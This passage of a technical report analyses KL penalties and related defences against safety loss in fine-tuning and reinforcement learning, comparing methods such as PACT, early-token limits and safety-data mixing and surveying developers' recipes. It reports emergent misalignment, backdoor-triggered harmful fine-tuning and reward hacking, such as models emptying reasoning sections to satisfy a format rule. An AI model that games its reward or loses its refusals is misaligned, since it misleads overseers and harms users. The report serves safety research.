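$$\frac{2}{\gamma_t} \ln\left(1 + e^{\gamma_t \Delta_t}\right),$$

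and its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $2/(1 + e^{-\gamma_t \Delta_t})$. This multiplier is 1 at the start of training. It shrinks as the new model makes the token more probable than the reference does, and a larger $\gamma_t$ makes it shrink faster. The same loss can also be derived from a reinforcement learning objective with a separate KL coefficient at each position.

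The parameter $\gamma_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as probable as under the reference model, the multiplier is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore keep learning the content of an answer after it has almost stopped learning a new way to begin one.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, averaged over three runs. Before fine-tuning, every figure was below 2%.

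| Training data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, early-token limits | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, early-token limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger (tested with it) | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
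| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data also made Llama-2 less safe, and the early-token limits reduced this effect. With the limits, Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics fell by 4.3 points and its scores on the other two tasks fell by less than 2 points, while Gemma's scores barely fell.

The method did much worse when other researchers tested it on newer models with more harmful data. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* used it as a baseline when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 4,500 mathematics examples and 500 harmful ones. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 80% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 7% before fine-tuning. It also learned no mathematics, scoring 56.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.7%. These researchers were promoting a competing method and may not have tuned the baseline as carefully as its designers would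 have, but limits on five positions are clearly not a general solution.

### A penalty on safety-related tokens

The competing method, PACT, restricts the KL term to particular tokens wherever they could occur in an answer. To find these tokens, its designers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions safely. At each position, they subtracted each token's probability under the pretrained model from its probability under the aligned model. They then averaged the differences and kept the 50 tokens with the largest averages. The top ten include "cannot" and "but", as well as a comma, "or" and "provide".

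To test whether the 50 tokens matter, the researchers changed the tokens' scores while the pretrained model was answering harmful prompts. Without any change, 33.5% of its answers were harmful. Making the 50 tokens much more likely reduced this to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens left it at 35%. Blocking the 50 tokens raised it only to 41.5%, so the pretrained model could still avoid harmful answers in other ways.

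PACT then applies a forward KL penalty to these 50 tokens, using the customer's own training examples. It multiplies the reference's probability for each token by that token's average difference and rescales the results, but leaves the new model's probabilities unweighted. A model identical to the original is therefore still penalised, which wouldn't happen under the standard objective. The penalty pulls the model towards the tokens that safety training had favoured most, which may help to explain why some PACT models ended up safer than they started.

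PACT also changes how the reference probabilities are computed. On a harmful training example, the reference model predicts each token after reading the dangerous request and part of a harmful answer. As Qi and colleagues found, aligned models often continue such an answer, so the reference gives little support to refusing. PACT therefore computes a second prediction from the partial answer alone and takes a weighted average of the two sets of token scores. The second prediction gets more weight when the new model spreads its probability over more of the safety tokens than the reference does without the request, which PACT treats as a sign of uncertainty about refusing. This weight stays between about 0.27 and 0.73 at the start of an answer and fades at later positions.

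With 10% harmful data, PACT gave these results on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PACT | Harmful on HarmBench, ordinary | Harmful on HarmBench, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.7% | 80.9% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
| Sentiment | 95.9% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 20.5% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 13.5% |

PACT preserved most of the accuracy and was far safer than ordinary fine-tuning, but it didn't restore the original 7%. It also reduced harmful answers from 87% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B and from 86% to 14.5% on Gemma-2-9B.

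In an experiment that added PACT's components one at a time, changing the reference prediction reduced harmful answers the most. On the news task, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left 73% of HarmBench answers harmful. Restricting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens reduced this to 69%, and weighting those tokens reduced it to 51.5%. Adding a reference prediction made without the request brought it down to 10.5%. The final component, which fades out that prediction, raised the figure slightly to 13.5% but improved accuracy and one of the other two safety scores.

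Constraining only selected tokens can also preserve safety without a KL term. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) penalise squared changes in the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of "I", "cannot" or both. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 62.3% of harmful prompts without the penalty and to none with it. Llama-3 did so for 47.3% without the penalty and 4% when it covered both words, compared with 12.7% for the original model.

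However, a token's probability can change even when its logit doesn't. Suppose "I" has a logit of 5 and "Sure" has a logit of 0, and no other word is likely. The model says "I" 99.3% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Sure" to 10, the model says "I" only 0.7% of the time, and the penalty is still zero. Bach and Tran's results suggest that this didn't happen much in their runs, but nothing in their loss prevents it. They also used a stronger penalty for high-risk datasets than for harmless ones, and a provider may not know which kind a customer has uploaded.

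### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments so far, models became more willing to answer harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is broader, because a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may recommend self-harm or express racist views in reply to unrelated questions. A provider who checks only the customer's data could miss the danger, since the examples may contain subtle errors but no openly dangerous requests.

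*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared a KL penalty with several alternatives. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of either insecure code or subtly bad advice about law, medicine or security. They then asked the model unrelated open-ended questions and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

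The KL penalty used the customer's data and $\beta = 0.1$. LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activations. Persona-vector steering adds an internal pattern associated with "evil" behaviour during training, so that the weights don't need to learn it, and removes the pattern afterwards. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses training instructions that tell the model to be evil. The remaining methods in the table mix in 5% extra safe data, either at random or by selection.

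| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Misaligned answers on the trained topic (mean) | Incoherent answers to unrelated questions (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vectors | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
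| Random safe data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected safe data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The four columns after the method names give the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Every figure is a percentage from a single training run.

The KL penalty removed about nine-tenths of the emergent misalignment and produced the fewest incoherent answers. But it also roughly halved how often the model showed the bad behaviour in the training data. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback because they want a defence that lets the model learn the customer's task and blocks only the wider effects. A provider is unlikely to mind if its model fails to learn bad medical advice, so this result matters mainly because it suggests the penalty may also block legitimate but unusual tasks.

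Selected safe data did best overall. Kaczér and colleagues searched a large collection of harmless instructions and answers for examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. They had trained those misaligned models on topics other than the one being tested. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the tuned model less coherent, so the researchers removed the refusals.

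The ranking was less clear on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. With the KL penalty, 0%, 5.8%, 2.5% and 2.9% of answers were misaligned after training on code, legal, medical and security data, respectively. With selected safe data, the figures were 0.3%, 4.0%, 7.9% and 5.7%, so the penalty did better on all but the legal data. However, the penalty still suppressed behaviour on the trained topic much more, and raising the share of selected data to 20% reduced misaligned answers to 1.3% or less in all four cases.

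Varying the coefficient on the 7B model shows how narrow the useful range can be:

| KL coefficient β | Legal: unrelated questions | Legal: trained topic | Medical: unrelated questions | Medical: trained topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.8% |

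On legal data, no coefficient stopped misalignment from spreading to unrelated questions while leaving the trained behaviour intact. On code, $\beta = 0.03$ nearly did. With that penalty, 0.5% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, as were 50.2% of answers on the trained topic, compared with 51.6% on that topic without a penalty. A provider using one coefficient for all customers would therefore be too strict with some and too lenient with others. The 3.0% for legal data at $\beta = 0.1$ should match the 2.2% in the previous table, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much these results vary.

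### Harmless tasks that the penalty can block

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether models could still learn a harmless task, using arithmetic problems in which the operators either kept their usual meanings or had new ones. With the usual meanings, the model trained with the KL penalty scored 48.2%, compared with 37% for ordinary fine-tuning. When plus and times were swapped, the model trained with the penalty scored 0%, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. On two harder versions, it scored 0% or 1%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 34% and 38%. None of the other defences they tried on this task prevented the model from learning it.

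In theory, $\beta = 0.1$ need not prevent a model from learning such a task. If both losses are averaged over the same tokens, the weighted-average formula gives the new token a probability of at least 91%. With the reverse KL, the probability is about 97% when the reference model gives that token a probability of 1 in 1,000. The failure may therefore be partly due to how the code scaled the KL term or to training for only one pass over the data. Coefficients from different papers cannot be compared without such details.

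The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got none of the answers exactly right, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. This is a single run too, but five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning varied by only about 0.7 points, so random variation is unlikely to be hiding a large loss. Learning a mostly unfamiliar language apparently conflicts less with the model's existing behavior than learning a new meaning for a familiar symbol.

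Kaczér and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with three runs per setting. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty and to 88% with $\beta = 0.1$, but fell to 61% with $\beta = 1$. Persona-vector steering, one of the best defences in supervised fine-tuning, prevented any improvement in accuracy. Mixing in 5% safe data did not reduce the gain.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

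The methods differ in several ways at once, which makes their results hard to compare:

| Method | Prompts | Tokens | Form of the penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Customer's | All, with the first five most restricted | Log ratio for the training token | Aligned model |
| PACT | Customer's | 50 safety tokens | Forward KL | Aligned model, with and without the request |
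| Kaczér and colleagues | Customer's | All | KL, written with the new model first | Aligned model |
| SafeGrad | Provider's safety prompts | All | Forward KL | Aligned model |
| Bach and Tran | Customer's | One or more refusal words | Squared change in logits | Original model |

A KL penalty on the customer's prompts is convenient because the provider needs no extra data. It can affect the model's behavior on other prompts only through the weights that all prompts share. The loss does not guarantee this effect, but Kaczér and colleagues show that it can be enough, since a penalty on legal questions sharply reduced misalignment on unrelated questions.

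Suppose a customer uploads only mathematics problems, and the reference model begins an answer to one with a refusal once in a million times. If fine-tuning makes such refusals a thousand times rarer, this adds only about $10^{-6} \ln 1000$, or 0.000007 nats, to the forward KL. The same weight changes could remove most refusals of dangerous requests while barely increasing the penalty computed on the mathematics problems. The penalty would be large if it were computed on dangerous prompts, which the reference model nearly always refuses. Adding only a few such prompts to a large mixture may not be enough, because a big change on them can still have little effect on the average.

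A forward KL penalty on separate prompts is closely related to mixing in safe data. Apart from a constant, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is the cross-entropy on responses sampled from the reference. Training on enough of the aligned model's own answers therefore has the same effect, while training on answers from another source also teaches that source's style. Kaczér and colleagues tested this kind of data by having the aligned model answer general, harmless prompts. On the 32B model, an extra 50% of such data reduced misalignment to 0% after training on code and 0.06% after training on legal data, with almost no incoherent answers. Misbehaviour on the trained topic was 57% and 26%, compared with 57% and 31% without a defence. The KL penalty on the customer's data had cut it to 23% and 8%. In these single runs, keeping the model close to the reference on other prompts interfered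 far less with the customer's task than keeping it close on the task itself.

A provider still has to choose those other prompts. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples from one topic, such as medicine, and one kind of request, such as advice or summarising. The misalignment spread more strongly to other topics with the same kind of request than to other kinds of request on the same topic. They didn't test a KL penalty, but this result suggests that the prompts for one should cover different kinds of request as well as different topics. Askin and colleagues also found that aligned data from almost any combination of topic and request restored good behaviour, so the exact choice may matter less than having some aligned data.

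### The direction of the penalty and the text it reads

RLHF measures the penalty on the model's own responses, but supervised fine-tuning normally measures it on the customer's answers. The penalty then doesn't cover the answers the tuned model would write itself, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used. In a harmful training example, most positions come after the answer has started to comply, where an aligned model may comply too. PACT addresses this problem with a second reference prediction, and pairing safety prompts with safe answers avoids it.

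The direction of the KL still matters at each token, because the forward KL increases more when a common behaviour is lost. If the reference refuses 99% of the time and fine-tuning reduces refusals to one in a million, the forward KL is 13.6 nats and the reverse KL is 4.6. This is still only a mathematical argument, because none of these experiments compared the two directions with everything else held fixed.

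### When the penalty applies

A penalty may not need the same strength throughout training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They told a teacher model to favour a certain animal, had it write solutions to mathematics problems, and removed any that mentioned the animal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining solutions raised the average probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points across five models.

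The method applies a forward KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 for the first of three passes over the data, then reduces the coefficient steadily to zero. The trait being suppressed was a preference for dragons or otters, which is not a safety failure, and it increased by only 0.9 points. Mathematics accuracy rose by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Applying the penalty early balanced learning and suppression better than a constant penalty did, and applying it late balanced them worse.

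Emergent misalignment may develop on a different schedule. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that it appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping early eliminated it while keeping 93% of task performance on average. With medical data, however, early stopping avoided a related spread of untruthful answers in only 67% of cases. A penalty that fades to zero would be weakest when emergent misalignment appears. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and others in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back.

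A provider that controls all later training can keep the KL penalty on, but a developer that releases a model's weights can't enforce it once others train the model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to make the model robust before any later fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models of several sizes on school mathematics, using many settings, and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed.

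Their method trains the original model to keep the highest possible reward under the worst later change within a given KL budget. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, this replaces a prompt's average reward with

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big],$$

which gives rare failures much more weight. If a refusal scores 1 and a harmful answer scores 0, reducing harmful answers from 1% to 0.1% raises the ordinary average by only 0.009. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it raises this quantity by 0.15, because harmful answers that already have some probability are the easiest for later fine-tuning to amplify. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that models trained this way lost substantially less safety in later fine-tuning, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning.

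## What developers' published training recipes show

Experiments can vary the KL coefficient β while holding everything else fixed, but most use small models. Technical reports describe how developers trained the models they released, and some give a value for β and a reason for choosing it.

InstructGPT's developers compared the KL penalty with another way of preserving a model's abilities. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains, RLHF made their models worse on public benchmarks. They tried raising β, and they also tried adding a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

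$$J(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\ln \pi(x)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretraining data and γ is the weight on it. Mixing in pretraining data limited the loss better than raising β did. The best values of β were about 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. The pretraining term made little difference to how much labellers liked the answers.

A likely explanation is that the KL penalty compared the models only on responses to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term trained the model directly on a much wider range of writing. However, pretraining text is poorly suited to preserving safe behavior because it contains few examples of an assistant refusing a dangerous request.

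### DeepSeek-R1's moving reference

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models that learned to reason at length by solving problems with checkable answers. The first, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. Its KL coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the reference model changed about 25 times.

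The developers explain that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. As in Safe RLHF, the reference moves, so the penalty doesn't limit the total distance from the original model. The coefficient is also very small, at β = 0.001. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt to a standard deviation of one, so one standard deviation of reward offsets roughly 1,000 nats of KL divergence.

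R1-Zero's KL penalty could not preserve refusals, because the reference was a pretrained model that had none to preserve. For the released R1, DeepSeek put safety into the reward by training a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, which it used in a second stage of reinforcement learning. That stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. They therefore relied on early stopping even though they also used a KL penalty, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works much like early stopping.

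### Who keeps the penalty and who drops it

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published two months after R1, omits the KL penalty. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, also omits it. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes later Mistral models trained with the same recipe, presumably also without a penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) covers a large Chinese model for coding and agent tasks, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) covers a smaller project on science and mathematics questions. DeepSeek's later reports are *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

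Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, adds two cases, Moonshot AI's Kimi models and TMax. Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal.

| Recipe | Date | KL term | Coefficient | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Towards the supervised model | Best at about 0.01–0.02 | Limits over-optimisation |
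| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | Towards a reference replaced every 400 steps | 0.001 | Balances exploration and stability |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Dropped | 0 | Reasoning models move far from their start anyway |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | Dropped | 0 | The policy diverges regardless, and the reference costs compute |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Kept | Varies by domain; weak or zero for mathematics | Domains benefit from different strengths |
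| *Ministral 3* | January 2026 | As in Magistral | 0 by implication | Reuses Magistral's recipe |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | February 2026 | Dropped | 0 | Speeds up improvement |
| *Aryabhata 2* | May 2026 | Dropped | 0 | Not enough GPU memory |
| TMax | June 2026 | Dropped after a test | 0 | A small penalty lowered reward |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | Up to 2026 | None, according to Lambert | 0 | – |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, final stage | June 2026 | Towards several expert models | One weight per expert | Combines the experts' skills |

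These are prominent examples, not a full survey, and nearly all of them have openly released weights. Closed laboratories seldom publish their coefficients, so the trend in open recipes doesn't show what they do. Incidents of misbehavior don't show this either, because a model that misbehaves may still have had a KL limit during training, as Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher did.

The recipes also lack controlled comparisons of training with and without the KL penalty. DAPO's developers added their techniques one at a time and raised a model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%, but none of those steps tested the penalty's removal. Magistral's developers changed several parts of GRPO at once. Their results show that a developer can train a strong reasoning model without the penalty, but not that removing it made the model better.

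### The case for removing it

One argument is that checkable answers remove much of the original need for a KL penalty. RLHF needs the penalty partly because a learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. DAPO replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. Lambert says such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation.

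Rule-based rewards can still be gamed, however. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model learned to leave its reasoning section empty and give only an answer, which the format rule accepted. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses simply contained extra pairs of tags. The argument also doesn't cover rewards that depend on another model's judgement. In Ministral 3's general training stage, a language model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria met. Mistral used the same GRPO recipe for this stage as for mathematics and code.

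A second argument against the KL penalty is that training has to move the model far from its starting point. DAPO's starting model solved almost none of the AIME problems, and training taught it to write long chains of reasoning. If a new style of reasoning adds 0.1 nats of divergence per token, a 10,000-token response has a divergence of 1,000 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 100, far more than the 2-point difference in reward between a wrong answer and a right one.

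DAPO's developers conclude that the KL penalty is unnecessary, while Magistral's developers say that the policy diverges substantially under GRPO with or without one. Magistral's claim may be true of the small coefficients in common use, but a large enough coefficient would limit the divergence at the expense of learning, as β = 1 did in Kaczér and colleagues' mathematics runs.

The third argument for omitting the penalty is that it requires more memory and computation. The reference is a second copy of the model, and it has to process every response that the policy generates. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes of memory. Aryabhata 2's developers omitted the penalty because their two H100 GPUs could not hold both models, not because of a judgement about what the penalty does.

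Work on agents has also raised concern about drift from the model that generated the training data. Developers often generate responses with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. Long tasks make this worse because the model may change while a task is still running. Lambert says this drift is now the main cause of failure, more than drift from the starting model. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

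GLM-5's developers handle the mismatch by discarding tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. Their paper writes this limit as β = 2, but it isn't a KL coefficient. Like PPO's limit on each update, this rule doesn't tie the policy to an earlier aligned model.

### The case for keeping it

The best-documented reason for keeping a penalty is stability. In the visual-spatial experiments, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) compared runs with and without a penalty on a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on a mathematics benchmark for most of training, but its score then began to fall. The model trained with the penalty kept improving and was consistently better on general benchmarks. The researchers attribute the difference to forgetting.

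*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end of a task. That term penalized divergence from the policy that had just generated the data, so the result supports limiting the size of each update rather than keeping the model close to a trusted one. TMax's developers found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they left it out.

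In some settings, a small KL coefficient (β) has little effect. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained 150-million-parameter models to solve mathematics problems and found that β = 0 performed much like the default of 0.001. Only a high coefficient stopped the models from converging on a single answer format.

The other reason to keep the penalty is that a reward covers only what it tests. A mathematics reward is the same whether or not the model would still refuse a dangerous request. If training weakens refusals, only a term that compares the model with an earlier version of itself would counteract the change. Since the penalty applies only to the training prompts, this argument is much stronger for a mixture of prompts than for mathematics alone. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers trained reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, so they could drop or weaken the penalty for mathematics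 without dropping it everywhere.

They also corrected how GRPO estimates the penalty. Let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token. The usual estimate is

$$\rho - \ln\rho - 1,$$

which averages to the reverse KL over the policy's own samples. Training uses its gradient, however, and that raises the token's log probability with weight $\rho - 1$. If the policy has made a token 1,000 times less probable than the reference does, the weight is 999, whereas the true gradient of the reverse KL has a weight of $\ln\rho$, or 6.9. Rare samples can therefore cause violent updates. DeepSeek's correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, which produces the right gradient.

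The uncorrected version has another consequence. Averaged over samples from the current policy, its gradient is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y)\big],$$

which is the gradient of the forward KL. Two recipes with the same written objective and the same β can therefore apply penalties in different directions.

### KL terms in the final stage

Dropping the penalty from one stage doesn't always remove KL divergence from the whole recipe. GLM-5 went through separate stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, and its developers warn that training on one goal after another can erode earlier skills. Their final stage therefore uses the finished models from earlier stages as teachers. The model answers prompts from a teacher's own training set, and each token receives the signal

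$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Its average is the negative of the reverse KL from the teacher, so this stage resembles a KL penalty with no reward beside it.

DeepSeek-V4's developers trained a separate expert for each domain and then trained one model to minimise a weighted sum of its reverse KL divergences from all the experts. If the weights add up to one, the best policy for a prompt is proportional to

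$$\prod_i \pi_{E_i}(y)^{w_i},$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is an expert and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose that two equally weighted experts refuse a dangerous request 99% and 50% of the time. If they otherwise answer alike, the combined model refuses it 91% of the time. An expert that lost its refusals while learning mathematics could thus weaken those of the final model, unless the developers gave it no weight on such prompts.

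### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, comparing supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on each task. GRPO used only a success-or-failure reward, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding, truthfulness and instruction following. The GRPO models improved at the new task while their other scores stayed almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing other abilities, most sharply in the mathematics runs.

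To find out why, the researchers built a much smaller test. They first trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it on a new task that accepted any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so any even digit was a correct answer for an image of a 4. How much the network forgot about clothing depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the reverse KL and at most 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, a similar curve explained 71%.

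Suppose the starting network sees a 4 and answers "4" with probability 60%, "8" with probability 20%, and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes the correct answers the network already gives more likely. If it keeps their proportions, the network ends at 75% "4" and 25% "8", with a reverse KL of 0.22 nats. Supervised training on examples always labeled "8" also leads to perfect accuracy, but with a reverse KL of 1.6 nats.

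Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they did supervised training on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Second, they compared four methods on the science questions. The two that learned from the model's own samples moved the model less than the two that learned from fixed data, whether or not the method used wrong answers as negative examples.

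For a reward of 0 or 1, and under certain conditions on the policies that training can reach, policy-gradient training provably converges to the policy that is closest to the starting policy in reverse KL among all those that always succeed. If training can reach any distribution, this is the starting policy with every failing response removed. The formula for $\pi^*$ approaches the same policy as β goes to zero. So in the ideal case, dropping a very small penalty makes almost no difference, which agrees with the result in *Echo Chamber*. This would mean that the collapses in other experiments happened because training failed to reach the optimum, not because the optimum moved.

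The closest policy that solves hard problems can still be far from the starting model, so this result is compatible with the large divergences that DAPO's and Magistral's developers describe. That policy can also be unsafe if the reward is incomplete, as in the earlier example of working code with security holes.

None of the benchmarks measured refusals or harmful answers, and the language model was small. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models or why a larger KL divergence causes forgetting. They also did not study reinforcement learning from outdated samples, which GLM-5's agent training involves.

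*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) addresses safety more directly, concluding from experiments and a theoretical analysis that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can improve reasoning without degrading safety. This is encouraging for such recipes, but it applies to the whole training method and doesn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues measured misalignment with and without a KL penalty, but in supervised fine-tuning.

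### The debate over plans and sentences

Participants in an online AI safety forum have debated how much protection the KL term gives. One argued that successive reinforcement learning algorithms have increasingly favoured small changes in a model's behaviour, which should make the model less likely to achieve its goal in an extreme, unintended way unless similar strategies have already worked in training. The same writer conceded that this reduces the tendency without eliminating it, and that designers want small changes in outcomes rather than in the probabilities of actions.

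Another participant objected that the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences. It prevents gibberish, and a strong penalty keeps the text natural, but it does little to restrain a model's long-term plans or preferences. The model could still write long, elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking.

RL's Razor gives the first argument some support, since a model that learns from its own samples can reinforce only strategies it already tries. Over thousands of steps, though, a rare strategy can become common enough to reinforce further. The objection is mathematically too strong, because the KL divergence of a whole response covers any plan expressed in it. In practice it is often right, because a plan can add most of its divergence at the point where the model adopts it, as the teacher's silence did. If the reference model would follow a plan once in a million times,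 making that plan certain adds only 13.8 nats. At DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, that lowers the objective by 0.014, so a slight gain in reward would outweigh it. At a coefficient of 1, the penalty would be 13.8, far more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

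## Auditing and adjusting the trade-off

Most of the calculations so far needed only a few facts about a training run, such as the reference model, the value of β and how the developers scaled the reward. An auditor who has them can check specific claims about a model, and can sometimes work out what its training favoured.

### Records to request

| Record | Claim it can test |
|---|---|
| Every reference checkpoint | The model stayed close to one that was already safe |
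| β with the scale of the reward, or the budget K | The limit was tight enough to matter |
| The prompts used to measure KL | The limit covered dangerous requests |
| KL over the course of training, with its spread across prompts | The limit held throughout, and on individual prompts |
| The KL estimator and its place in the code | Training applied the penalty in the written objective |
| The cost model, the cost limit and the multiplier's history | Training met a stated limit on harm |
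| Results on held-out prompts | The limit also holds outside the training set |

The reference checkpoint is the most useful item because an auditor can run new tests on it. If the reference answers a dangerous prompt harmfully once in 1,000 attempts and the new model's divergence on that prompt is 0.1 nats, the bad-event bound limits the new model's rate of harmful answers to at most 3.7%. If the developers replaced the reference during training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, the auditor also needs the original reference to measure the total change.

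β means little without the reward scale. An auditor can question a stated K too. A budget of 20 nats looks generous for a reward model trained on 30,000 comparisons, since Aouad and colleagues found that the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of their number.

Tracking the KL divergence over training can show when a model's behaviour changed abruptly, and so which checkpoints to examine. An average over prompts can hide a large change on a few of them, so the auditor should also ask for the highest values for individual prompts.

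The high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues is unusually easy to check because it leaves a record of a cost limit, a permitted probability of failure and a test on held-out prompts. An auditor could repeat the test with new prompts. The optimization problem they state also includes a KL budget, but they train with a KL penalty instead. The final test checks only the learned cost, so passing it is not evidence that the divergence stayed within any budget.

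### Estimating KL from samples

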